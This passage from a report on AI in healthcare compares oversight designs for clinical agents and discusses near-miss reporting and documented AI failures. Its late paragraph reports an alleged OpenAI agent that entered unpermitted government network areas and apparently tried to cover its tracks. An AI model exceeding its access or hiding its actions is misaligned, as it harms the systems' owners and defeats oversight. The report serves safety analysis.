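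Kim and colleagues warn that their agents could make correlated errors, especially when they run on the same underlying model, as they all did in the main comparison. Some other results also suggest that extra agents may not help. A majority vote among five agents did worse than a single model on at least two tests, including one of multiple-choice questions about health and safety, where the vote scored 85.2% and the single model 90.8%.

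The order of the checks also matters. The system's scores fell most when the researchers removed the first tier, and putting the strongest model there worked nearly as well as using it in every tier. This makes sense because if the first tier finds no problem in a case, the other tiers never check it.

#### Too many escalations

Checkers that make different mistakes catch more errors, but they can also raise more false alarms. Suppose each checker in the example wrongly objects to 5% of the 980 correct proposals, and the hospital sends a case to a physician whenever any checker objects. Three copies of one model would send 65 cases, including the 16 real errors they catch, while three independent checkers would send about 160.

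If each review takes two minutes, the copies create 130 minutes of work and the independent checkers create 320. The ward physician, who has 15 minutes an hour for review, has 180 minutes in a 12-hour shift. By the load formula, her load is 72% with the copies and 178% with the independent checkers, so the checkers, though safer in theory, would give her more work than she has time to do.

The hospital could instead send a case to the physician only when at least two of the three checkers object. If the checkers' errors are independent, this rule would send the physician about 25 cases and miss about two errors, both fewer than with a single checker. If the checkers are three copies of one model, the rule would make no difference. A hospital could find out whether its checkers' errors are independent by testing them on cases with known errors.

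The higher tiers in Kim and colleagues' design can also refuse an escalation, which would spare staff some false alarms. But each refusal leaves the decision with AI, and a wrong refusal could keep a case from reaching the only person able to correct the mistake. The hospital would have to include refused cases in its audits.

Fixed rules complement language models because the two fail in different ways. A rule that compares dates will reject last month's kidney test however convincing the agent's explanation is. But it will miss a sentence in a nurse's note saying that the patient has been vomiting her tablets, which a language model might catch. A hospital could use rules for the checks it can state exactly and AI checkers for the rest, and limit how many cases the AI checkers can send to staff per shift.

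### The designs compared

The table gives the two AMIE arrangements separately because they place very different demands on physicians.

| Design | Who decides | Human time | Tested on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinGuard | Fixed rules; a clinician signs high-risk orders | Effect unknown; a person approves each action at level 1 | Invented patients and past records | Wu and colleagues |
| Dementia-care design | Fixed rules; a person approves consequential actions | Effect unknown | 18 constructed scenarios | Medda and Gong |
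| Decision2Care | Fixed rules applied to a model's probabilities | Depends on how many cases someone reviews | 546 past admissions | Bao and colleagues |
| Guardrailed AMIE | A physician, after the interview | About 40% less than a full text consultation | 60 simulated consultations with actors | Vedadi and colleagues |
| AMIE with live supervision | The clinician at the appointment; a supervisor can stop the chat | A physician for the whole chat, plus the usual appointment | 100 real patients | Brodeur and colleagues |
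| Tiered Agentic Oversight | An AI agent, unless the system asks for a clinician | Grows with the number of escalations | Test questions; 20 scenarios with six doctors | Kim and colleagues |

Only AMIE with live supervision has been used with real patients, and it needs the most physician time. Nobody has yet tested the designs meant to save time on a working ward. Tests on past records can measure accuracy but not how staff respond. In the guardrailed AMIE study, real physicians responded to cases played by actors, but they had no other patients waiting.

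Several of the results also depend on one hospital. The MIMIC-IV records used to test ClinGuard and Decision2Care come from Beth Israel Deaconess, where the live AMIE study took place. It is a large academic hospital with good records, which makes it a favourable place to test software that reads charts.

The designs could be combined, since they control different steps. For the levofloxacin order, a hospital could use ClinGuard's rules to check the date of the kidney test and a log like Decision2Care's to show what led to the proposal. The dementia-care rule could keep the request open until the physician or the pharmacist accepts it, though whoever accepts it would still have to read it.

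### What hospitals allow now

Organisations that use agents mostly let them prepare clinical decisions but not make them, as Seattle Children's does with its assistant. Vedadi and colleagues describe similar limits at K Health, an online primary care service. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but a licensed clinician reviews the transcript and talks to the patient, and a physician must explicitly review every prescription before the service issues it. Utah's prescription pilot is unusual because it aims to remove this review in stages.

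Other services let the software talk to patients more freely but limit the topics or supervise it closely. Hippocratic AI, a US company, uses agents for fairly low-risk conversations, such as reminders to take medicines and calls after discharge, while another AI agent monitors them for safety concerns. The telehealth service Alan offers a chatbot called Mo but excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This should catch many errors quickly, but a doctor must be free during each conversation, and a patient may act on the advice before the doctor reads it.

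Companies that sell agents to hospitals propose a similar boundary. In *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) sort agents by risk and would forbid them to act alone wherever patient safety depends on the result. Hospitals could start from these categories, but the evidence for the design again comes mainly from synthetic data.

Hospitals can't always decide how much an agent may do. According to Wu and colleagues, EHR suppliers commonly let other companies' software read patients' records but tightly restrict its ability to place orders, create tasks or send referrals. A hospital may have to negotiate a contract for this write access, and some suppliers provide it only through their own platforms, with separate certification. An outside company's agent might therefore read the kidney result and work out the right levofloxacin dose but be unable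 to enter even a draft order. The physician would have to type the order in herself, which gives her a reason to look at the dose but uses up some of the time the agent saved.

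## How AI near-misses are reported and counted

When a nurse catches an AI error in time, she protects her own patient, but she has to tell someone who can fix the cause if later patients are to benefit. Hospitals collect these warnings through incident reports. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of incident reporting, describes two assumptions behind the practice: that many near-misses usually come before a major harmful event and share its causes, and that staff who were present can describe conditions that everyone would otherwise soon forget.

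### Definitions and hard cases

- An adverse event is harm to a patient that results from healthcare rather than from the illness itself.
- A near-miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but did not reach the patient.
- An unsafe condition is a circumstance that makes harm more likely, even if it has not yet affected anyone's care.

Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) gives an example of an unsafe condition, though it didn't involve AI. One Sunday night a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She tested her colleagues' pagers, found that none worked, and posted a nurse at the monitors. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed.

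Definitions of "adverse event" and "near-miss" vary. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* cites a World Health Organization definition of adverse events that includes incidents that could have caused harm. Pennsylvania has its own categories, which Rebecca Jones, the authority's research director, explains in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. A "serious event" causes death or an unanticipated injury that needs additional care. An "incident" causes no such injury, and a near-miss is an incident that someone intercepts or corrects before it reaches the patient.

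If the junior doctor in the methotrexate example had changed "once a day" to "once a week" before anyone signed the sheet, that would have been a near-miss, because the error could have killed the patient but did not reach her. Correcting a misspelled street name would not count as a near-miss, and many corrections fall between these two cases. Jones asks whether it counts as an event when a clinician disregards an AI recommendation that was not ideal but not necessarily wrong. She suggests that clinicians may not report such cases because they expect them when working with AI.

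Suppose nobody opens a sepsis alert for three hours, and the patient gets antibiotics late but recovers fully. The error reached her, because she went three hours without treatment, so this is a no-harm event, which Pennsylvania would count as an incident. Staff might call it a near-miss because she came to no harm. It would be an adverse event if the delay had put her in intensive care. If the model had never produced an alert, staff might not realise that there was anything to report.

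The last case is a false entry that nobody has used. An ambient scribe writes "no known drug allergies" after a patient has described a severe reaction to penicillin, and the physician signs the note. This is an unsafe condition. If a physician then orders penicillin and a nurse stops the order, the event is a near-miss. If the patient takes a dose, it is a no-harm event if she doesn't react and an adverse event if she does. The error is the same each time, so a hospital that counts only adverse events will learn about it only after a patient is harmed.

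### From the ward to the regulator

Suppose the nurse stops the penicillin because the patient mentions her allergy. A report of this near-miss could lose the AI's part at any of four stages:

1. On the ward, the nurse sees a wrong allergy entry in a note that a physician signed. Nothing tells her that a scribe drafted it, so she reports "allergy missing from chart". She may also just correct the entry and report nothing.
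2. The hospital's safety team files the report as a medication error. If the form has no field for AI, someone has to open the audit log to discover the scribe's role. Otherwise the team may conclude that the physician was careless.
3. The state database receives the team's account. An analyst who searches it for "AI" or the scribe's name finds nothing.
4. The device regulator may never hear about it. A scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, and US rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but not near-misses.

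If mention of the AI's role were lost half the time at each of the first three stages, only one in eight such reports would reach the state database with the AI identified.

Tools that do count as medical devices can also be hard to find in regulators' records. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 databases worldwide in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* and found that most do not label devices as AI-enabled. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but its threshold for inclusion is unclear. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to declare that a product uses AI, and marketing may influence that decision. Approvals, adverse events and recalls are often in separate databases, so researchers have to match them by product name, which can differ between countries.

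Some problems are never reported because there is no single moment when something went wrong. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that gradual drift is not a reportable event for the FDA. If a sepsis model slowly gets worse, staff may see only a series of late diagnoses that seem unrelated.

### What Pennsylvania found

Pennsylvania is a good place to look for AI near-misses because its hospitals must report far more than injuries. Licensed facilities have to report every event that harms a patient or could do so (Ro, 2026, *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*). According to the Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report*, Pennsylvania is the only state that requires reports of safety events however minor. The state's reporting database holds more than 5.8 million reports and is the largest of its kind in the country, according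 to Kepner and Jones (2026) in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*. It received 326,672 reports in 2025, of which 96% were incidents.

In October 2025 the authority published a preliminary study of the AI-related reports, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025). Taylor found "very few" reports in which AI caused or contributed to an event. Taylor describes the material as a limited sample and gives no search terms, time period or count, so readers cannot repeat the search or calculate what share of all reports involved AI.

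The events came from small and large hospitals and a range of departments. AI's main roles were predicting when patients would get out of bed, interpreting monitor data, reading images and taking dictation. In most reports, AI had detected a problem or helped to prevent one. For example, it had found abnormalities on scans that a person had missed. It had also warned staff that patients were about to leave their beds. In many of these reports, the warning was correct but staff could not reach the patient in time to prevent a fall.

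In the few reports where AI contributed to the problem, it had misread an image or overwhelmed staff. After one hospital's monitoring device got a new AI program, it produced far more notifications, which reportedly delayed staff in identifying an urgent finding.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI prevents more errors than it causes. When software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, the software is the main point of the story and the reporter will probably mention it. When a scribe leaves out an allergy, the reporter may not know that a scribe was involved. Taylor gives several reasons why the database may undercount AI's contribution to errors:

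- The reporter doesn't write "AI" or the product's name.
- Staff don't know that the software uses AI, or that its design contributed to the event.
- Staff don't understand how the AI contributed, so the report leaves out important details.
- A clinician follows a poor recommendation, and nobody discovers the mistake until much later.

The authority now asks hospitals to include "AI" and the product's name in their reports. This should make reports easier to find when staff know that AI was involved. It will also increase the number of AI reports, even if AI tools become no more dangerous.

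### FDA reports and recalls

Manufacturers must report device problems to MAUDE, an FDA database, and clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. Two studies have linked MAUDE to the FDA's list of AI devices: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Reuters did its own count for a February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, which also cited an August 2025 research letter on recalls. The Reuters count in the table comes from Ground News' summary of the investigation.

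| Source | Devices covered | Problem reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 cleared by July 2023 | 489, about 36 devices | 113, of 40 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 approved by August 2024 | At least one for each of 52 devices | 43 devices |
| Research letter cited by Reuters | FDA-authorised AI devices | Not given | 182, linked to 60 devices |
| Reuters investigation, from Ground News | AI devices | At least 1,401 | Not given |

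The totals can't be added together because they overlap and cover different devices and dates. The two studies are also becoming outdated. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026.

Of the 489 reports that Lin and colleagues found, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 were of injuries and one was of a death. They call all of these adverse events, although many of the malfunctions may have hurt nobody. Most of the reports may not concern the AI itself. In the Reuters count, at least 115 of 1,401 reports, or about 8%, cited problems with software or an algorithm. The maker of a surgical navigation system told Reuters that FDA reports show only that its system was in use when an adverse event took place. The company has an interest in saying so, but a report alone doesn't establish a cause.

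Near-misses are rare in the FDA's data. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% (about 43) described harm and 4% (about 11) described near-misses. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, incidents outnumber serious events by 24 to one. The comparison is rough because many incidents reach the patient and so are not near-misses, but it suggests that most near-misses with AI devices are never reported to the FDA.

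Recalls are also a poor measure of how often AI fails. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls. Software problems caused 85 of them, such as when software showed images back to front or brought up another patient's scan. Other recalls involved a short battery life, a cracked handle or lubricating grease that had the wrong effect. One product accounted for 27 recalls. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold on its own. Ordinary hardware faults probably explain some of the difference.

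Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among 43 recalled devices concerned how people used them, affecting 12 devices. They searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, but 22 of the recalled devices appeared in neither. The search relied on product and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. But if it was broadly right, someone watching only these sources would have had no warning about half of the devices that were later recalled.

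### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × events per use × share of events reported

Counts of error reports can be misleading when comparing AI tools, because they depend on how much each tool is used and what share of its errors staff report. Suppose a hospital has two ambient scribes, and in a year staff file 30 reports about errors by scribe A and 90 about scribe B. A wrote 10,000 notes and B wrote 90,000, so there were three reports per 1,000 notes for A and one for B. An audit then shows that A's users report 10% of its errors and B's users only 2%. B therefore has the higher true error rate, at about 50 errors per 1,000 notes compared with 30 for A, even though it had fewer reports per note.

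Kepner and Jones report that the number of reports in Pennsylvania rose by 3.6% in 2025, while the preliminary rate for hospitals fell from 32.5 to 32.0 per 1,000 patient days. Patient days are a reasonable denominator for patient falls, since every inpatient can fall, but not for AI errors, because one patient's stay may involve nine AI outputs and another's none.

The FDA's reports don't include how often each device was used, so they can't be used to calculate adverse event rates. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 655 of the 691 devices. Some of these devices may be very safe, but others may be rarely used, or may have failed without anyone reporting it.

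Hospitals can get the number of uses from the tools' logs. The share of events that staff report is harder to measure, but the monthly samples described earlier would help. If a checker finds five harmful errors in a random sample of notes and staff had reported only one of them, staff are reporting roughly 20% of such errors. The hospital would need a larger sample to be confident of this figure. Without such a check, managers can't interpret a rise in reports. As'ad (2026) notes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that a rise could mean either that safety is getting worse or that staff are reporting more.

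### ECRI's ranking

ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put AI in diagnosis first on its list of safety concerns for 2026, which it announced in March in *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026). According to the trade magazine 24x7, ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices drew on scientific literature, safety events and other data for the list.

The list ranks AI in diagnosis against reduced access to rural healthcare, inadequate pain management for women, and confusing medicine labels. No database counts the harm from all of these in the same way, so ECRI's experts had to rank them by judgment. They can also give weight to harm that hasn't happened yet, which a count of past events would leave out. It's reasonable to warn hospitals before injuries accumulate, but the ranking doesn't establish that AI in diagnosis harmed more patients than anything else on the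 list.

ECRI's ranking does not contradict Pennsylvania's finding of very few AI reports. ECRI's fifth concern is that healthcare workers fail to recognise and report harm.

### What a useful report would contain

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a set of fields for AI incident reports. The table fills in these fields for the missing penicillin allergy, using invented details, and lists where a hospital might get each answer.

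| Field | Example | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Ambient scribe, version 4.1 | AI inventory |
| Intended use | Drafting notes for a physician to check | AI inventory |
| Clinical setting | Emergency department, evening | EHR |
| State of the input | Two people talking over a monitor alarm | The recording, if the hospital kept it |
| Output and its uncertainty | "No known drug allergies"; no warning shown | Audit log |
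| User's response | Physician signed without editing | Audit log |
| Action that followed | Physician ordered penicillin; nurse withheld it | EHR and nurse |
| Severity | Near-miss; could have caused a severe reaction | Safety team |
| Affected subgroup | Patients who need an interpreter | EHR and nurse |
| Corrective action | Allergy added; vendor informed | Safety team |
| Recurrence | Two similar reports in six months | Incident database |
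| Number of uses | 3,200 notes that month | Scribe's log |

Most paper incident forms would not record the AI tool's version or the number of times it was used. These two fields may be the most valuable, because the version can link errors to an update and the number of uses can turn a count of errors into a rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin include the number of uses only where it can be defined. A use is easy to define for a scribe that writes separate notes, but harder to define for a monitor that recalculates a score every 15 minutes.

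A nurse needs to supply only what she saw if the hospital can fill in the rest of the template's twelve fields from its records. She could not fill in all twelve during a shift, and she wouldn't know most of the answers. The researchers have not tested the template in practice, so nobody yet knows whether it would improve reports or prevent harm.

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is trying to connect its AI oversight to its existing safety reports. Nicoleta Economou, who directs its AI evaluation and governance programme, described the work in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Duke is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark events that involved AI. It has also opened an inbox for other complaints about AI tools, which go to the governance team. Clinicians who understand AI help review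 the reports, and they investigate the causes with the people accountable for the tool.

The inbox is a sensible addition because a confusing screen or a flood of notifications can be an unsafe condition long before anyone would file a safety report. The flag is less reliable because the reporter has to know that AI was involved. MedStar Health, another US health system, has a similar option. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for a problem that AI caused. MedStar also plans to test its AI tools regularly so that it doesn't have to wait for someone to notice an error.

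A hospital could also have the safety team check the audit log for every serious report, whether or not anyone had flagged AI, to see which tools had contributed to the patient's care. But with nine AI outputs in a stay, nearly every report would involve an AI tool, and a reviewer would still have to work out whether any of them had contributed to the event.

### Why staff don't report

AI can produce errors faster than staff can report them. Ratwani said that in MedStar's evaluations, ambient scribes made multiple errors in each patient encounter. The British GPs surveyed about their scribes mostly found errors less often. Even so, a GP with two to eight faulty notes a day would spend 10 to 40 minutes reporting them, at five minutes each. That could use up the half hour that the scribe saved in the Wisconsin trial.

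Most errors in AI-drafted notes are minor, so GPs could report only the ones that might have caused harm. The EHR could also record every difference between a draft and the signed note, which would take GPs no extra time. A safety team could read a sample of these edits to find patterns, although many edits are matters of style and the record would not show errors that nobody corrected.

Blame is a particular problem when a clinician has already approved the output. A physician who later discovers the missing allergy has to report an error in a note she signed. Nurses may also hesitate to report, since about half of those in Black Book's survey said managers use AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching. ECRI ranked a culture of blame eighth among its concerns. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI recommends a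 "just culture", in which staff can admit honest mistakes without fear of punishment, and wants hospitals to encourage them to speak up about problems with AI.

A blame-free culture doesn't help staff report AI near-misses if they don't know that AI was involved. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes poor reporting of device problems in general partly to people not connecting an event with a device and not knowing how to report it. Economou adds that patients may not know when AI influences their care. A hospital could keep a visible label on AI-drafted text after a clinician signs it, so that the nurse who found the wrong allergy entry would see at once that an AI scribe had written it. At the VA, which had no category for AI in its incident reports, nobody could identify the notes that chat tools had written.

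### Required or voluntary reports

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary systems miss most problems. *Bending the patient safety curve*, a 2023 article, says many studies have found that voluntary reports and manual investigations detect less than 10% of safety problems. A legal duty to report also makes it harder for a hospital to look safe by not reporting problems. Nine of Canada's 13 provinces and territories required healthcare providers to report adverse events as of 2021, according to *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*.

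Pennsylvania has required reports of even minor events for more than 20 years but has found very few that involved AI. A duty to report doesn't help a nurse recognise that an AI scribe wrote a sentence. If the duty covered every corrected draft, a hospital with 100 physicians who each corrected two drafts a day would have to file 200 reports a day, and its safety team would have little time left for the important ones.

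Near-misses are better suited to voluntary reporting, supplemented by samples and automatic records of edits. Voluntary reporters choose what to describe, so their reports can't measure how often errors happen, but one nurse's detailed account can reveal a fault. A legal duty to report makes more sense for deaths and serious injuries, which are rarer and easier to recognise.

Vendors could reasonably have wider duties than hospitals. The FDA already requires manufacturers to report device problems, and Ong and colleagues expect a similar duty in the European Union once part of its new device database is running. But a manufacturer often learns about an error only if a customer reports it. Ratwani notes that contracts for EHR software typically protect the vendor from liability, and he sees the same pattern developing with AI. This gives vendors less reason to look for errors that nobody has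 reported. A rule could at least require them to publish how many times customers used each version of a tool. Many vendors could get that number from their own logs without taking clinicians' time.

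## Documented failures and near-misses

Few reports in incident databases identify AI's part in an error, so most of the detailed cases come from inquests, a privacy regulator, lawsuits, and patients who read their own records. These sources differ in reliability, since an inquest jury or a regulator has examined the evidence, whereas a lawsuit sets out one side's allegations.

### A false diagnosis of diabetes

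A healthy Londoner in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his medical history together. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traces the error to a summary by Annie, an AI tool that helps GP practices process incoming documents. *Fortune*, which published the article, reviewed the man's records.

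He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary didn't mention this and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The address looks like sample text, so the tool may have reproduced an invented example instead of misreading a real letter. Anima Health, which makes Annie, did not answer *Fortune*'s questions, so the cause is unclear.

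A medical summariser at the practice was supposed to catch the error. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, said the summariser had noticed it and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. He called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told *Fortune* that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The false entry is well established, but Noble is the only source for how it got through.

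Noble mentioned distraction but not a shortage of staff. A quieter office might have helped, though someone with plenty of time can also save the wrong version. Software could prevent this mistake more easily by replacing the AI's draft with the reviewer's version as soon as the reviewer starts editing.

The patient got an unnecessary invitation and briefly worried that he was ill. Because the error reached him, this was a no-harm event, not a near-miss. The outcome could have been much worse if an emergency doctor had relied on the drug list. Anima had registered Annie with the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and devices, in the lowest-risk class, which also covers bandages. The company is now seeking registration in a class with stricter controls. Noble did not mention any change at the practice.

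### Scribe errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official patients' watchdog, began to study ambient scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records, according to Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes four of the errors it collected:

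- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the damage.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

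The Next Web argues that these scribes didn't invent anything and only got real sentences slightly wrong. That fits the missing "null" but not the Prozac entry, since there was no sentence about Prozac to get wrong. A doctor reviewing the note can delete the Prozac line if she remembers the conversation, but she may have to open the test result to restore the "null".

Clinicians were supposed to catch these errors when they approved the notes, but patients often noticed them instead. The Next Web attributes this to busy clinicians glancing too quickly at fluent notes. This is plausible, and more time would probably have helped, but the watchdog collected these cases from the public and did not investigate the workload in each case. Patients are also an unreliable safeguard, because they will notice a letter that lists a drug they have never taken, such as Prozac, but may have no reason to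 doubt the reported result of a nerve test they have just had.

Nobody has publicly answered for these four errors, because The Next Web does not name the products or hospitals. The NHS in England uses 27 different scribes, so readers also cannot tell whether one product made most of the mistakes. In a separate case, Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a patient who believed that a GP had missed information because AI had summarised it, although a GP can also miss information in a full record.

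The MHRA has not classified ambient scribes as medical devices. Its guidance excludes software that only transcribes speech from medical device rules, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be covered. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as transcribers. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told *Fortune* that summarising manipulates the original text and so gives the software a medical purpose. By his reasoning, most scribes would count as devices because they summarise speech.

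Official approval might not have prevented the errors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that AI scribes recommended by Ontario's government produced incorrect and invented content in simulated consultations.

The errors have prompted some official interest. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is examining how scribes may harm hospital patients and who is accountable for their safety, according to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*. It expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, but has already found signs that hospitals' ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to reveal new risks. Experts told HSJ, a trade publication for health managers, that some providers don't know about the MHRA's reporting system and others are too busy to use it.

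### An alarm that someone reset

Sometimes the software works and staff don't respond. Oxevision uses an infrared camera to monitor patients in the bedrooms of mental health wards. It can measure pulse and breathing rates, and it alerts staff when a patient has been in the bathroom, out of the camera's view, for more than three minutes. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026) calls it AI-powered and reports that around 40% of NHS trusts use it in inpatient mental health services. The bathroom alert is little more than a timer, so it is better evidence of how staff respond to automation than of how well AI predicts.

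Morgan-Rose Hart, 18, was a patient at a hospital in Harlow run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. On 6 July 2022 she told staff she was going to take a shower. At about 3.30 p.m. the system sent its three-minute alert. Someone reset it without checking on her, although the trust's policy required a physical check. Staff found her unresponsive about 50 minutes later, after she had harmed herself, and she died on 12 July. In 2023 an inquest jury concluded that neglect had contributed to her death. INQUEST (2023), a charity that supported her family, published an account of the findings.

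Staff were supposed to observe the patient hourly, but they last did so in person at about 2.06 p.m., more than two hours before they found her. The jury found that staff had falsified observation records, and three workers admitted doing so. Most ward staff said they had no training in Oxevision, yet they mainly used it to complete their observations, which was also against policy.

The jury found failures of procedure and did not blame a shortage of staff, but the alert creates a lot of work. At the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into mental health care in Essex, Zephan Trent, an executive at the trust, acknowledged that patients commonly spend more than three minutes in the bathroom, but said staff must still respond each time and check that the patient is safe (*Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025*, 2025). On a hypothetical ward with 16 patients who each set off the alert four times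 a day, staff would have to respond 64 times a day. At two minutes each, that is more than two hours of work, nearly all of it for patients who are fine. A staff member who instead resets the alert from a screen saves those two minutes, usually without consequence.

More staff would have made the checks easier to do, but wouldn't necessarily have stopped people from falsifying records. Senior managers were ostensibly unaware of what was happening on the ward.

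No staff member accepted responsibility for resetting the alert. The trust evidently could not identify who had done it, since a member of its patient safety team confirmed that the person might still be working there. If staff had to log in individually and record what they had seen before closing an alert, the trust would know whom to ask. Senior management also approved an internal investigation report that had omissions.

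In 2025 Trent apologised to families for the poor care their relatives had received. He told the inquiry that staff should observe patients in person and use Oxevision only as an aid. This was already the policy when Hart died, so restating it changes little. Oxevision's developer, LIO Health, told Novara Media that the system makes patients safer and frees up staff time. But if staff still have to make every visit in person, the system can save time only on smaller jobs, such as recording the visit, and a ward that saves much more time than that may be skipping visits.

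Staff may also have skipped visits in a later case. Nicholas Markham died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service, after many hours overnight without a physical check. Ison Harrison's *A long wait for answers*, a law firm's account of the inquest, reports that staff rarely recorded his vital signs and repeatedly noted "movement". The last entry described him as asleep when he was already dead. Oxevision doesn't sound an alarm when a patient stops breathing, and the coroner found that some staff had misunderstood its purpose.

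The inquest established a serious failure of monitoring, but the coroner also concluded, in May 2026, that Markham died of natural causes and that earlier intervention would not have changed the outcome. England's care regulator, the CQC, tells providers in *Vision based monitoring systems* (2025) not to use these systems for surveillance.

### The transcription agent in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital held a virtual meeting about patients with liver disease. An AI transcription tool, Otter.ai, joined and recorded it without notice. Afterwards it emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to the 65 people on the invitation list. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients the physicians had discussed.

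A physician who had left a hospital in June 2023 installed an AI transcription tool on his own device in September 2024. He gave it access to his personal calendar, which still contained the hospital's recurring meeting invitation. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the AI agent attended the meetings even though the physician had not attended them since he left.

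The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) identifies two security gaps. A physician had used his personal email address for meetings, against hospital policy, and the organiser had not removed him from the invitation after he left, so his personal address stayed on the list when the hospital closed his work account. These facts come from the hospital's report to the commissioner, who accepts them as settled in the letter.

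Nobody was specifically responsible for checking for AI agents among the participants. The organiser could have removed the physician in about a minute at any time in the 15 months after he left. Neither the hospital's account nor the commissioner's letter suggests that workload was why this didn't happen. A busier organiser might have been more likely to forget, but even one with spare time would have needed a reason to look at an old invitation.

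The breach was hard to contain. The hospital told the 65 recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also directed the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. It notified five patients by letter on 17 December, 12 weeks after the meeting. The other two had died, so the hospital sent one patient's letter to the estate and added the other's to the patient record.

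The commissioner's office held the hospital accountable for containing the breach, even though the agent belonged to someone who no longer worked there. As custodian of the information, the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly to delete the recording. The office also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes access when staff leave, and virtual "lobbies" in which the host must approve each participant. It asked for an update by January 2026. The letter includes no response from Otter.ai.

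By then the hospital had changed its training and AI policy and had used a firewall to block AI scribes on its premises. The firewall probably wouldn't have prevented this breach, because the agent joined through an account outside the hospital. Removing former staff from invitations would have prevented it. A lobby should also work if the host reads the names before letting everyone in.

According to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network in the summer of 2026. The network held information about the country's universal health programme, and the agent appeared to try to cover its tracks. Unlike the agent in Ontario, which people had carelessly left with a valid invitation, this one allegedly entered areas it had no permission to use, so stopping it would have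 required stronger controls than removing old invitations. Bettelheim's article contains no reply from OpenAI and reports no harm to patients.

### Recordings and consent in California

In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego. He alleges that a clinic used the ambient scribe Abridge to record his July appointment without his consent, and that he found out only by reading his notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to agree to a recording. The patient also alleges that Sharp falsely documented that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

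The allegation about false consent statements is more serious for oversight. If it is true, an auditor checking the notes would have found consent recorded for patients nobody had asked, just as Hart's records listed observations that never took place. A hospital can test such records by calling a few patients and asking what they remember.

Asking for consent takes seconds, so workload is a weak excuse for skipping it, although a clinician running late might still forget. The clinic could set the scribe to stay off until the patient agrees on a screen. Kaiser, another California health system, told reporters that its process calls for staff to ask patients and anyone with them for permission, according to ArcaMax.

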